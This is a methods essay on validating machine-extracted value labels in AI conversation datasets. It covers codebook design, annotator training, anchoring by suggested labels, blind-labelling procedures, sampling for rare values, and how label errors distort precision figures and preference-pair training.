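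Degrees of support or resistance caused similar trouble. The prompt for response type defined strong support as "adding significant momentum" to the user's values, and mild support as keeping the same direction "with less force". Reviewers had the most difficulty when a conversation contained subtle or mixed signals. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a more recent study of how models react when a user disagrees with them, had experts and a language model sort what happened to the model's original claim into four outcomes. Agreement between two experts was only 0.54 after correction for chance. Even on items where both experts agreed, the language model matched them just 44.9% of the time. When the researchers reduced the four outcomes to two, keeping the claim or dropping it, the match rose to 85.2%. Merging categories is often sensible, but a study that merges mild and strong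 support can no longer show whether one model supports users' values more strongly than another.

Annotators need a rule for telling apart values with similar meanings. Obi and colleagues defined information seeking as the pursuit of information for immediate practical use, and wisdom or knowledge as learning for deeper understanding. They put a question about where to get a flu vaccination under information seeking, and "Which branch of [the] military has the most personnel?" under wisdom or knowledge. A new annotator with only the definitions could easily put the military question under information seeking, since it asks for one specific fact. The boundary matters a lot for the study's results because these are its two largest categories.

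Broad value names cause problems even when they have no close synonym. The University of Helsinki's *Agree to Disagree* describes a debate about self-driving cars in which both sides could be promoting "independence", because one side wants independence from AI and the other wants the independence that AI provides.

Annotators also need to know how many values to mark when several seem plausible. Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues told annotators to look for the most prominent value and to mark a second only if they were truly torn. *Value FULCRA* (2023) similarly limits the labels for an assistant's answers to the values that the assistant most prominently reflects or opposes. If an extractor lists every value it can find and annotators mark only the main one, the extra labels will count as mistakes.

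Annotators need a way to record that they found no value. According to *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025), the Touché23 crowdworkers had to select between one and five values per argument, so even an argument with no clear value was given at least one. Leaving the boxes empty is ambiguous, because it could mean that the annotator found no value, couldn't tell, or skipped the item. Arora and colleagues avoided this by having annotators write "None of the above values present". Imamovic and colleagues offered an "Uncertain" label but discouraged its use, because uncertain sentences aren't useful for training a model. This keeps more data for training, but some of the labels will be guesses.

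### One page of instructions

Arora and colleagues' instructions fit on one page. They define values as "character traits or behaviors expressed in text" and explain two of the 15 values with examples. Humor covers jokes, playful language or an understanding of humor. Honesty means that the text "mentions limitations or capabilities of the assistant", so the loan advice doesn't count as honest, because the assistant never mentions its own limits. The extractor had no such definition and could attach "honesty" to any answer that seemed to fit, so annotators who followed the instructions closely were checking for something narrower than what the extractor had labeled.

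The page doesn't define the other 13 values. Annotators were to use their "own judgment", which makes the check largely descriptive in Röttger and colleagues' sense, even though its result is a precision figure. The page also doesn't mention requested text or ordinary helpfulness. Precision for empathy was only 38%, and Arora and colleagues suspect that ordinary helpfulness is the reason. Language models sound empathetic by default, so annotators may have ticked the box only when an answer was more empathetic than usual. If so, many of the "errors" arose because the extractor and the annotators applied different rules.

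Curiosity and engagement are easy to mix up under these instructions. The page warns that values can overlap. For example, a follow-up question may count as engagement, curiosity, an attempt at personalization or a combination, "depending on the context". The page doesn't explain which context points to which value. An annotator in doubt would naturally copy the sample justification further down, "Engagement: The text kept the conversation going through follow-up questions". But Arora and colleagues use follow-up questions to illustrate curiosity in the introduction to their paper, which annotators had no reason to see.

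The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Precision was 83% for engagement and 54% for curiosity. If the researchers drew the three distractors at random from the other 14 values, engagement would have appeared beside curiosity only about a fifth of the time (3/14). In the other cases, annotators could still have left curiosity blank because they had learned to think of follow-up questions as engagement, but the extractor may also have been wrong. Ticks overlapped slightly more for curiosity and empathy than for the average value, so the annotators may have broadly agreed on what these two values mean, while the extractor applied them differently.

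### Rewriting a vague rule

An invented exchange shows what a better rule could do. A man writes that he has taken up the cello at 58 and that his bow hand hurts. The assistant explains how to loosen his grip, suggests shorter practice sessions and ends by asking, "What made you take up the cello?"

A vague rule such as "Curiosity: the text shows interest. Use your own judgment" can lead annotators to label the same text differently. When an assistant ends its reply with a question about the user, one annotator ticks curiosity because the question shows interest in the user. Another ticks engagement because it keeps the conversation going. A third ticks personalization because it is about that user in particular. A fourth ticks nothing, reasoning that chatbots always end with a question. The researcher can't tell from these answers whether the extractor's label, "curiosity", was right.

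A revised rule could sort questions by what the answer is for:

- Tick "personalization" if the assistant could use the answer to improve its help with the user's request.
- Tick "curiosity" if the question is about this user or subject and the request doesn't depend on the answer.
- Tick "engagement" if the question would fit almost any conversation, such as "Would you like to know more?"
- Give each question one label. If two seem to fit, use the one higher on this list.

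The label is curiosity because the assistant can help with his hand without knowing why he took up the cello. "Does it hurt in your thumb or your little finger?" would be labeled personalization. The tie-breaker covers questions like "Are you playing for fun or preparing for an exam?", which sound like curiosity but could affect the advice about practice time.

Annotators would probably agree more under the revised rule, but partly because it draws an arbitrary line. Some people would call an unnecessary personal question nosy, and a model trained on this kind of "curiosity" would learn to ask more of them. The extractor also produced its label without the revised rule, so if only the annotators get it, some of the measured errors will come from the revision. It would be better to put the same wording in the extractor's prompt and run it again. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* used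 one codebook for both the language model and the experts who checked it. Clear rules seem to help models as well as people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that explicit classification rules improved agreement between models and people more than prompting techniques did, such as giving the model a role to play.

### Pilot rounds and agreement after joint training

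Researchers run pilots because it is hard to foresee every question annotators will have. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes the usual routine. Several people label the same documents, and the researchers measure agreement and revise the guidelines where people differed. Anyone who joins later first labels a few documents for which the researchers already have answers. The researchers can retrain a newcomer who does badly, but it is better to improve the guidelines, since the same gap may well confuse the next one.

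Models can help find texts worth discussing. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* recommends having language models apply the draft codebook and sending people the texts on which the models disagree, because these are more likely than random ones to expose an ambiguous rule. These texts are harder than average, so they shouldn't count towards the extractor's final accuracy.

The five annotators in Obi and colleagues' 2024 audit of hh-rlhf were researchers with backgrounds in ethics, computing and human-computer interaction. To prepare, they held several rounds of discussion, coded examples together to explore the data, and agreed on a procedure for settling disputes. They then took a 200-text test, reaching a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, before the main annotation of 6,501 texts began.

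Obi and colleagues concluded that several coders can apply the labels consistently once they understand the list of values. The agreement score of 0.85 supports this for these five people after their discussions. It is weaker evidence that other people using the written list would assign the same labels. People who talk through examples together develop habits that the codebook doesn't record, such as treating a question about the size of the army as a search for wisdom. A new team might split the two largest categories differently and still agree perfectly with one another.

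Giving a codebook to people who didn't help write it tests whether the written instructions are clear enough on their own. *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (2025) did this with a codebook for superficial criticism in reviews of research papers. Over three rounds, agreement in the first group of annotators rose from 0.31 to 0.38 after the guidelines were expanded, and then to 0.52 after worked examples were added. New annotators who had no part in writing the guidelines went through the same rounds and reached 0.32, 0.36 and 0.48. Practice may account for some of the rise in both groups, but most of the agreement evidently didn't depend on having written the guidelines.

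Other codebooks may work less well for new annotators. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators all agreed 62% of the time on whether a text contained stigma. Agreement fell to 39% in the next round, which included a new annotator. Harder texts could also have contributed to the drop.

A very short pilot is weak evidence that annotators will keep agreeing. For *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of how people work with AI coding agents, two annotators revised each codebook until they agreed on all labels for ten items. Two people who normally agree on 90% of items would pass that test by chance about a third of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%), and two who agree on 80% would pass about one time in nine. The researchers then measured agreement on more items, but all the annotators were authors of the paper, so the results don't show how well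 an outsider could use the codebooks.

In long projects, annotators keep finding new cases after the pilot. Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues' annotators met every week in their language groups to discuss difficult passages, and the project leaders updated the guidelines as decisions accumulated. This helps keep labels consistent between groups, but labels from the first month follow older rules unless someone revises them.

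### Choosing and testing annotators

Many studies test annotators before letting them start. *Whose Values?* gave annotators four practice posts and then a short test. Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues had annotators practise with flashcards, each with four possible answers, and then label a speech by the president of the European Commission and four news articles. For the Touché23 dataset, researchers admitted only the 27 crowdworkers who had passed the selection for an earlier dataset, and 13 of them took part. Gupta and colleagues hired professional annotators and let them submit sample annotations for review. They also decided in advance that two people who both think something is wrong, but for different reasons, count as agreeing.

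Test items with obvious answers show whether an annotator has read the definitions, but not how she will label borderline cases. Borderline items would show that, but if the researcher admits only people who share her answers, she raises agreement by choosing like-minded annotators. This is acceptable in a prescriptive study if the codebook contains the rule that decides the borderline case. In a descriptive study, it removes some of the differences of opinion that the study is supposed to record.

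Written justifications help explain disagreements during labelling. Suppose one annotator ticks curiosity for the cello answer and another ticks engagement. If both write "asks a follow-up question", they noticed the same thing and need a better rule. If one doesn't mention the question, she may have missed it, in which case a new rule won't help. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes a more structured version, in which annotators record which guideline they applied to each text. Researchers can then count how often annotators use each guideline and find the ones they apply to very different cases. Recording guidelines takes time on every item, so it may be worth doing only for the pilot and part of the main sample.

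Experts applying a difficult codebook agree with each other less than one might expect. *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann et al., 2026) describes the dataset from the European Commission project, for which 66 annotators with research experience in values labelled news articles and political manifestos in nine languages. It reports that chance-corrected agreement is typically only about 0.10 higher among experts than among non-experts. The researchers chose experts anyway because their judgments stay closer to the theory behind the labels, in this case Schwartz's.

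Imamovic and colleagues had an experienced linguist label some of the sentences that their students had labelled. The students had agreed with each other more on talks about entertainment than on most subjects, but when the researchers added the linguist's labels, agreement on entertainment was among the lowest. If the linguist was right, the students had mostly been making the same mistakes. But she was only one person, and some of the differences may have been matters of interpretation.

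"Expert" can also mean different things. The people who checked the labels in *Labels have Human Values* had postgraduate degrees in clinical psychology, but they may not have specialized in Schwartz's theory. For a label like "empathy" in a chatbot's answer, the only relevant expertise may be knowing the codebook well. And if a developer wants to know whether ordinary users would find the loan advice empathetic, a values researcher's opinion counts no more than anyone else's.

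## Keeping the machine's answer from influencing the annotator

Even with a clear codebook, an annotator may accept "empathy" for the loan conversation just because the extractor proposed it. She reads the advice with the word already in mind and decides that someone could call it empathetic. If the box had been empty, she might never have thought of empathy. This pull of a suggested answer is called anchoring. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974, and it is strongest when the suggestion is plausible, as value labels nearly always are.

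A machine's label can also help the annotator, for example by reminding her of a value she overlooked. Her final answer doesn't show whether the label helped or misled her. To measure the labels' influence, researchers need to compare annotators who saw them with annotators who didn't.

### The same texts with and without suggestions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, made this comparison with 410 crowdworkers and over 7,000 annotations. (The abstract in the conference proceedings gives 350 crowdworkers.) They mainly used 200 excerpts from small-group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Community workers had written a codebook of 20 labels for the excerpts, such as "not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

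The control group saw only the excerpt and the answer options. A second group also saw the words "Suggested tags:" and a list of labels from GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI. A third group saw the same list with the words "Suggested tags from AI:". For a fourth group, GPT-4's labels were already highlighted among the answer options. Each person was in only one group.

| Share of GPT-4's labels that annotators also chose | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
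|---|---|---|
| At least three of five annotators | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. Telling people that the labels came from an AI didn't keep the labels from influencing them. Highlighting affected unanimity most and produced the 38% figure.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, against the human labels. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one figure and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. Each model scored higher against labels that its own suggestions had influenced. The same GPT-4 output scored 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as plain text. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the annotators had seen Llama's suggestions instead.

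The effect varied by label. For "trust, rapport and relationships", GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. For discussion of the post-pandemic future, it stayed at 0.81, probably because people already agreed with GPT-4 about that label, so its suggestions had little to change.

The suggestions also changed what a reader would conclude about the conversations. Annotators in the control group labeled 4 excerpts as being about people basing their vaccine decision on data. With GPT-4's text suggestions, annotators labeled 19 that way. Similarly, if an extractor applies the label "justice" too freely and reviewers mostly accept it, an audit of an alignment dataset could overstate how often justice appears.

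The control group's labels may have been wrong. Crowdworkers who have to keep 20 labels in mind will overlook some, so the true number of excerpts about data may be higher than 4. But even if the assisted labels were better, 0.79 would be a poor estimate of GPT-4's accuracy, because GPT-4 had helped produce the labels it was scored against.

GPT-4's suggestions didn't save annotators any time. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them. Those who saw suggestions also had to rate them, which may explain the difference. Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident in their answers and reported understanding the task better.

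Schroeder and colleagues had mixed two questions into each annotator's work to test whether they understood the task. The failure rate was 11.6% overall and didn't differ significantly between the groups, so the questions did not detect the shift in the labels. The researchers had picked questions whose answers nearly everyone agreed on in an earlier trial, and an annotator can get such questions right and still follow the machine whenever they are in doubt.

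That task was deliberately ambiguous and the annotators weren't specialists, so experts might be harder to sway. *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* (Akter, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested six expert analysts, who assigned 13 topics to passages from schools' improvement plans. The analysts agreed with a language model 55% of the time when they worked unaided and 73% when they saw its suggestions. When the researchers also warned them about anchoring and told them to be sceptical, agreement was still 71%. Six people are too few to rule out that a warning helps a little, but it clearly isn't enough to remove the model's influence.

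An earlier stage of the same study, in which pairs of analysts drew up their own topic lists before assigning any topics, is relevant to free-form labels. The pair who worked unaided listed 15 topics, while the two pairs who had first seen the model's list of 8 listed 8 and 11. With one pair per condition, this could be chance, but it fits the worry that people who see a machine's list stop looking for what is missing from it.

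### Agreement between people who never speak

Akter and colleagues' analysts also agreed more with each other when they saw the model's suggestions. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.57 without suggestions, 0.71 with suggestions, and 0.69 with suggestions and a warning. Researchers usually take agreement between people who work separately as a sign that the labels are clear, because those people share only the text and the instructions, but annotators who see the same suggestions share those as well.

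Suppose it is so unclear whether "empathy" fits each of 100 conversations that annotators might as well toss a coin. The extractor proposes the label for 50 of them. If two annotators don't see these suggestions, they match half the time, and their chance-corrected agreement is 0.

Now suppose they see the extractor's answer. Each annotator simply follows it 60% of the time and tosses her coin otherwise. The probability that she ends up with the extractor's answer is

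0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

Two annotators match when both give the extractor's answer or both give the opposite one:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

Each annotator still says yes to about half the conversations, so chance agreement is still 0.5, and the corrected figure is (0.68 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.36. The annotators have no more insight into empathy than before, and they have never spoken to each other. Correcting for chance doesn't help because the correction only accounts for how often each person uses a label, not whether their answers came from the same source.

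Annotators' agreement with the extractor rises from 50% to 80%. Hiring more annotators makes this worse, because if five of them behave this way and the majority decides, the result matches the extractor 94% of the time.

### Which wrong suggestions people catch

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave people suggestions that the researchers knew to be right or wrong. Each of 2,784 crowdworkers looked at ten tables from company reports and judged whether a greenhouse gas figure, presented as an AI's reading of the table, was correct. The researchers had in fact written the suggestions themselves, and modelled the mistakes on ones language models had made in earlier work.

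Beck and colleagues randomly assigned people to eight conditions that combined three variations. Some people had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while others only had to reject it. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants could earn a 75 pence bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. The researchers measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

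People caught 82% of the errors in which the figure was miswritten, for example with two digits confused, and about 77% of those in which it came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke one of the rules in the instructions. For one table, the suggestion was right, but seeing this required knowing how companies count emissions from electricity, and only 21% of people accepted it.

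Most errors in value labels are of the kind that participants in the experiment missed. To spot the wrong "honesty" label in the loan conversation, an annotator has to remember that the codebook counts only the assistant's own honesty and apply that rule to a label that sounds right. However, every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether people missed these errors because of the suggestions or because the rules were hard.

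The three variations had little or no effect. People who had to enter a correct figure rejected fewer suggestions, including fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was about the same (68%, against 66% for the others). The bonus made no difference. Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start also made no difference, so a few early mistakes don't seem to make people more cautious.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. The more sceptical ones caught more errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers probably like AI more than most people do, so they may miss errors when they check automated systems themselves. In many studies of value labels, the researchers who built the extractor also check its labels.

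### Studies that found a smaller effect

Having the same people work with and without machine labels rules out differences between groups, but the order of the two rounds can affect the result. In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026), annotators labelled online comments about the housing market for features such as how concerned the writer was and what the writer blamed for high prices. They labelled one set unaided and then corrected a language model's labels for another. Agreement was much higher in the second round, and the mix of labels changed significantly. The model's labels didn't shift similarly, which suggests that the comments in the two sets weren't very different.

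Some of the increase may come from practice, though, since the annotators had more of it by the second round. A second round can raise agreement without any new suggestions from a machine. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts after agreeing poorly on how subjective the texts were, and their new scores had a correlation of 0.68. They had disagreed sharply on some of these texts, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

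In a trial by Langner and colleagues on 40 Polish texts, the two annotators agreed with each other and with the model 70 to 80% of the time when they could see its labels, and only slightly less when they labelled blind. This is evidence that anchoring can be weak. But the blind round came second, after the annotators had practised and seen how the model used each label, which would have made the drop in agreement look smaller.

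The task may also explain part of the result. Several of the 24 labels, such as "political" and "vulgar", describe fairly obvious features of a text. The annotators also seem to have agreed with the model nearly as often when they couldn't see its answers, so the suggestions had little disagreement to remove. In the New York experiment, by contrast, majorities of unaided annotators chose only 40% of GPT-4's labels.

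The trial's sample of 40 texts is small. If agreement on one emotion is 75%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 13 percentage points on either side. Combining 24 emotions narrows the range, but the labels all come from the same two people and 40 texts. The trial makes a huge effect unlikely for these labels but can't rule out a smaller one.

Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026) found in *When Hate Meets Facts* that annotation with a model's help gave nearly the same results as annotation by people alone. They labelled each of 1,615 claims from a white supremacist forum as a factual claim worth checking, an unimportant factual claim, or not a factual claim. With the model's help, they classed 671 claims as worth checking, compared with 641 for the all-human team. The two sets of labels had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.80.

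The first annotator labelled every claim without seeing the model's answers. A second person, the judge, then reviewed the 754 claims on which the annotator and the model differed or the model was inconsistent. The judge saw both labels in random order, without knowing which came from the model, and could also choose a third. The judge chose the annotator's label for 589 claims and the model's for 138.

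The annotator's unaided label therefore became the final one for about 90% of the claims, including 861 that never reached the judge and 589 on which the judge agreed with the annotator. Ocampo and colleagues also used this annotator's labels as one of the three votes in the all-human set, which makes the two sets more alike than they would be if they shared no labels. Their result is good evidence for having people label before they see the model's answer, but it provides little evidence about what happens when people see that answer first.

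This arrangement has two weaknesses. If the annotator and the model make the same mistake, nobody looks at the claim again. The judge also rarely chose a label that neither had proposed (27 of the 754 claims). That may be because one of the two was usually right, but seeing two suggestions can also anchor people.

These studies suggest that anchoring is strongest when the label is open to interpretation and people labeling on their own would often disagree with the machine, so researchers can expect more of it for "empathy" than for "financial prudence". The results from the six school analysts suggest that expertise doesn't remove it, but nobody has run a comparison of this size with experts on values.

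### What the rate of corrections can prove

Studies without a blind comparison sometimes report how many machine labels the reviewers changed. *MAVEN*, the 2026 study of political values in posts with images and text, did this carefully. Three models scored 1,157 posts on six values, from −2 (strong violation) to +2 (strong support). Eight people then reviewed the models' majority scores and changed 15.6% of them, or about 1,080 of 6,942. The paper reasonably concludes that the reviewers did more than simply approve the models' scores.

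But even if every change was a correction, the 15.6% change rate doesn't show how many wrong scores the reviewers missed. If they caught 82% of the errors, as people did with misspelled figures in Beck and colleagues' experiment, the models had got 19% of the scores wrong, and about 3% of all scores were still wrong after review. If they caught only 31%, as people did with the errors that broke a rule, the models had got about half the scores wrong, and about 35% of all scores were still wrong.

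A low rate of changes for one value doesn't prove that the models score it well. Reviewers changed 25.1% of the scores for peace and only 3.9% of those for democracy. Most of the posts probably had nothing to do with democracy, so 0 was an easy score to give. The three models gave the same score for democracy 75% of the time, more often than for any other value, but their chance-corrected agreement on it was among the lowest.

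The rate also depends on how strict the reviewers are. Changing +1 to +2 counts as much as changing +2 to −2, and some changes may have replaced a correct score with a wrong one.

The researchers later had the same eight people score 600 of the posts without seeing the models' labels. Chance-corrected agreement among them was 0.82, which is high. However, they had already reviewed these posts and discussed the difficult ones, so they may have remembered their decisions. Their agreement with each other also doesn't show whether the models' labels had anchored their earlier review. That would require comparing the blind scores with the models' scores, and the paper doesn't report this comparison. If the two differed on 25% of judgments, for example, seeing the models' labels had probably kept the reviewers from making more than a third of the changes they would otherwise have made. Annotators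 who had never seen the posts would provide a better test.

### A procedure for checking value labels

The safest method is to have annotators save their own labels before asking them about any labels that only the machine gave, such as "empathy" for the loan conversation. The researcher keeps both sets of answers, using the first to calculate the extractor's accuracy and the second to help explain the mismatches. If an annotator rejects "empathy" when asked about it, she disagrees with the extractor. If she accepts it, she may have overlooked it the first time, or the suggestion may have swayed her.

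In the second step, the software should mix the extractor's labels with distractors, as Arora and colleagues did in their check. Hiding the source isn't enough when there is only one set of suggestions. In the New York experiment, people followed labels headed "Suggested tags:" without being told where the labels came from. With distractors, the researcher can compare how often the annotator accepts each kind. If she accepts 80% of the extractor's extra labels and 75% of the distractors, she is agreeing with almost anything she sees.

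Some of the added labels should be deliberately wrong, to test whether annotators are paying attention. For the loan conversation, "violence" would again be too easy to reject. "Generosity" is better because it suits the topic of lending money to a brother, but the assistant advises the woman to limit the loan and insist on a repayment date. Several people who haven't seen the extractor's labels should first confirm that the planted label is wrong. The researcher should spread such labels through the whole task, tell annotators that some labels are wrong without saying which, and then remove the planted labels from the data.

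If an annotator accepts 12 of 30 planted wrong labels, her approval of 95% of the real ones is weak evidence that those are right. But catching all 30 doesn't prove that the machine isn't influencing her, because planted labels only work where an answer can be clearly wrong, and anchoring is probably strongest in ambiguous cases.

Annotators also shouldn't see the machine's reasoning before they decide. An extractor can easily write two persuasive sentences about how the loan advice shows care for the woman's relationship with her brother, and "empathy" will seem like a more reasonable label. Beck and colleagues cite an experiment in which misleading explanations made people perform worse even when the AI's suggestion was correct. Annotators can still check the reasoning, as Huang and colleagues' reviewers did, once they have saved their verdict on the labels.

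Rejecting a label should take no more work than accepting it. If annotators have to write a reason or find a better label only when they reject one, some will accept doubtful labels to save time. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the labels and another correct the rejected ones.

If labelling everything blind would take too long, the researcher can have annotators label a random subsample blind and show them the machine's suggested labels for the rest. If blind labelling takes 50% longer, as Langner and colleagues found, labelling 100 texts blind and 200 with suggestions takes as long as labelling 350 with suggestions. Labelling all 300 blind would take as long as labelling 450 with suggestions. The researcher should also choose at random which annotators work blind, and nobody should label the same text in both conditions.

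Both groups need the same question and the same list of answer options, with the extractor's choices highlighted for one group only. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of the suggestions with the effect of the format. The researcher can then calculate the shift for each label:

shift = agreement with the extractor when its labels are visible − agreement when they are hidden.

Suppose the extractor has labelled many answers with "empathy". Annotators who see the label accept it for 85 of 100 answers, and annotators who don't see it tick empathy for 60 of another 100. The shift is 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13 to 37. The study should report 60% as the precision for empathy, along with the shift. The same subtraction shows how much the suggestions raised agreement between annotators, and whether they made a label more common, as happened with decisions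 based on data in New York.

Small shifts are hard to detect. A researcher needs about 900 texts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 80% to 85%, so finding no significant difference with 40 or 100 texts shows only that the shift isn't very large. The shift can also differ between labels. If it is large for "empathy" and close to zero for "financial prudence" in a big enough sample, annotators can keep checking prudence with the machine's answer visible and use the slower blind labelling only for empathy.

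## Choosing the sample and correcting totals for label errors

Even with blind labelling, the accuracy figure can mislead if annotators label texts that differ from the ones the study is about. The simplest safeguard is a random sample, in which every text in the dataset has the same chance of selection. The share of correct labels in the sample is then a fair estimate of the share in the whole dataset. The margin of error depends almost entirely on the size of the sample. If 450 of 500 randomly chosen labels are correct, the accuracy is probably between 87% and 92%, whether the dataset has 50,000 texts or 5 million.

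### Feedback conversations and general traffic

Huang and colleagues had no such sample, because their reviewers could read only conversations that users had submitted as feedback, while the results describe a week of general traffic. People may be more likely to send feedback after an unusually good or bad conversation. Claude states its values more openly when it resists or reframes what a user wants, so if this happened more often in the feedback conversations, their values were easier to extract. But feedback conversations may also be harder to label than average, and nobody outside the company can tell whether these were easier or harder.

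Reweighting can correct part of the mismatch between the feedback conversations and general traffic. In general traffic, Claude resisted the user's values in 5.4% of conversations. If it did so in 20% of the feedback conversations, each verdict on a conversation with resistance should count for about a quarter of its normal weight, and each verdict on the other conversations should count for slightly more than its normal weight. Reweighting only corrects for differences that the researcher has measured.

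Outsiders could also check the extractor on public conversations. Huang and colleagues ran their prompts on a few examples from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Checking a large random sample from WildChat would show how well the extractor works on a different assistant's answers to different users.

Even a random sample can include too few items from some groups to compare them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for 91% of the conversations in the main sample, so a random sample of 80 would include about seven from all other models combined. A researcher who wants to compare models has to draw a separate sample for each.

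### Rare values and missed values

Three quarters of the 3,307 AI values that Huang and colleagues found each occurred in fewer than one conversation in 2,500 (0.04%). A random sample of 80 conversations has at most a 3% chance of containing any particular one of these values, and collecting 50 examples of it would require reading at least 125,000 conversations. The 80 checked conversations had only about 320 labels, so at least nine in ten of the values can't have been checked. The 98.8% therefore mostly describes common labels such as "helpfulness" and "professionalism", and gives hardly any information about rare ones such as "filial piety".

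The remedy is to draw extra texts that have the rare label, which is enough to estimate precision. Estimating recall also takes texts without the label. Suppose an extractor has found justice in 1,000 of 100,000 texts, and annotators check some from each group:

| | Extractor found justice | Extractor didn't find it |
|---|---|---|
| Texts in the dataset | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Texts checked | 200 | 300 |
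| Checked texts where annotators found justice | 160 (80%) | 3 (1%) |
| Estimated texts with justice in the dataset | 800 | 990 |

The extractor's precision is 80%, and its recall is 800 out of 1,790, or 45%. Pooling the checked texts without accounting for the two groups' different sizes would overstate recall as 160 out of 163, or 98%.

The 45% recall estimate is very uncertain because it depends on just three texts, out of 300, in which annotators found justice. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.9%, which puts recall between 22% and 70%. Even if annotators had found none, the extractor could still have missed about 1,000 texts, as many as it labelled.

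Checking texts where missed cases are likely helps more than just checking more texts. The researcher could split the 99,000 texts into those with a related label, such as "fairness", and those without, and check a larger share of the first group. The sample still has to include some texts from the second group, or the researcher will miss any cases of justice there.

### What 79 out of 80 can show

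Huang and colleagues report an accuracy of 98.8% ± 3.3% for extracted AI values, which is consistent with 79 correct out of 80. This range runs from 95.5% to 102.1%, but accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

The ± 3.3 seems to come from the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions that works better than simpler ones when the result is close to 0% or 100%. It includes every true accuracy that would make the observed result reasonably likely. For an observed share p in a sample of n, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

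[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 79/80 and n = 80, the formula gives 96.5% ± 3.3 points, or about 93.3% to 99.8%. The study prints the correct margin but centers it on 98.8% instead of 96.5%. The interval extends much further below 98.8% than above it because a single error in 80 is a fairly ordinary result for an extractor that fails 5% of the time. The study's other margins are also centered on the wrong value. For response type, it reports "90.0% ± 6.7%", but the interval is about 81.5% to 94.8%.

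The error rate could thus be as low as 0.2% or as high as 6.7%. At those rates, a reviewer would have rejected between about 700 and about 21,000 of the lists from the 308,210 conversations. The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for lenient reviewers or for feedback conversations that were easier than the rest.

### One average for fifteen values

An average over several values can hide large differences between them. The mean precision of 76.67% that Arora and colleagues report covers 15 training sets of very different sizes, with 100 checked answers from each:

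| Value | Pairs in the set | Pairs whose preference was reversed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| violence | 637 | 407 | 99% |
| deception | 1,780 | 1,095 | 97% |
| legality | 8,543 | 4,104 | 94% |
| honesty | 31,483 | 17,197 | 84% |
| engagement | 8,899 | 4,470 | 83% |
| personalization | 11,598 | 5,731 | 82% |
| humor | 5,211 | 2,801 | 80% |
| justice | 3,590 | 1,731 | 79% |
| open-mindedness | 5,826 | 2,849 | 78% |
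| privacy | 6,425 | 3,252 | 77% |
| creativity | 30,779 | 15,209 | 73% |
| fairness | 12,418 | 6,132 | 69% |
| discretion | 2,628 | 1,444 | 63% |
| curiosity | 15,758 | 8,452 | 54% |
| empathy | 66,509 | 35,352 | 38% |

The plain mean of 76.67% gives all fifteen values the same weight, so it is the expected precision for a value picked at random from the list. But the empathy set has about a hundred times as many pairs as the violence set and makes up 31% of the total. Multiplying each precision by the size of its set and adding the results gives about 136,700 correct labels out of 212,084, so the expected precision for a randomly picked training pair is 64%. This assumes that the 100 checked answers are representative of their set.

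Neither average is much use for training a model on one of the sets. For empathy, the 95% interval for the share of labels that passed the check is about 29% to 48%, so even at the upper end, most labels failed. That is roughly 41,000 doubtful pairs, more than the whole honesty set.

The best way to divide checks among the values depends on which figure matters. With 100 answers checked per value, the 64% has a margin of error of about 3.6 points. If Arora and colleagues had divided the same 1,500 checks in proportion to set size, the margin would have been about 2.2 points, but the violence set would have got only four or five checks. Equal samples were sensible because the study trains a separate model for each value.

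### How a wrong label can reward the wrong answer

When the extractor found a value only in the rejected answer of a pair, Arora and colleagues swapped the two answers so that training rewarded the answer labeled with that value. They did this in 110,226 of the 212,084 pairs, or 52%.

Suppose the chosen answer to the loan question is the careful advice, and the rejected one is "He's your brother. Just give him the money." If the extractor labels only the rejected answer as empathetic, the pair goes into the empathy set in reverse order, and the model learns to prefer telling the woman to hand over £4,000. The researchers accepted worse advice in such cases in order to teach empathy, but if the label is wrong, the model learns the worse advice without learning empathy.

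A wrong label on the chosen answer does less damage because the pair stays in its original order, so the model still learns to prefer an answer that someone had judged better.

Missed labels matter here too, because the method relies on the value being absent from the other answer. If both answers are empathetic but the extractor labels only one as such, the model learns little about empathy from that pair. If the extractor labels only the less empathetic answer, the pair trains the model to be less empathetic. The human checkers looked at only one answer per pair, so they couldn't detect either problem.

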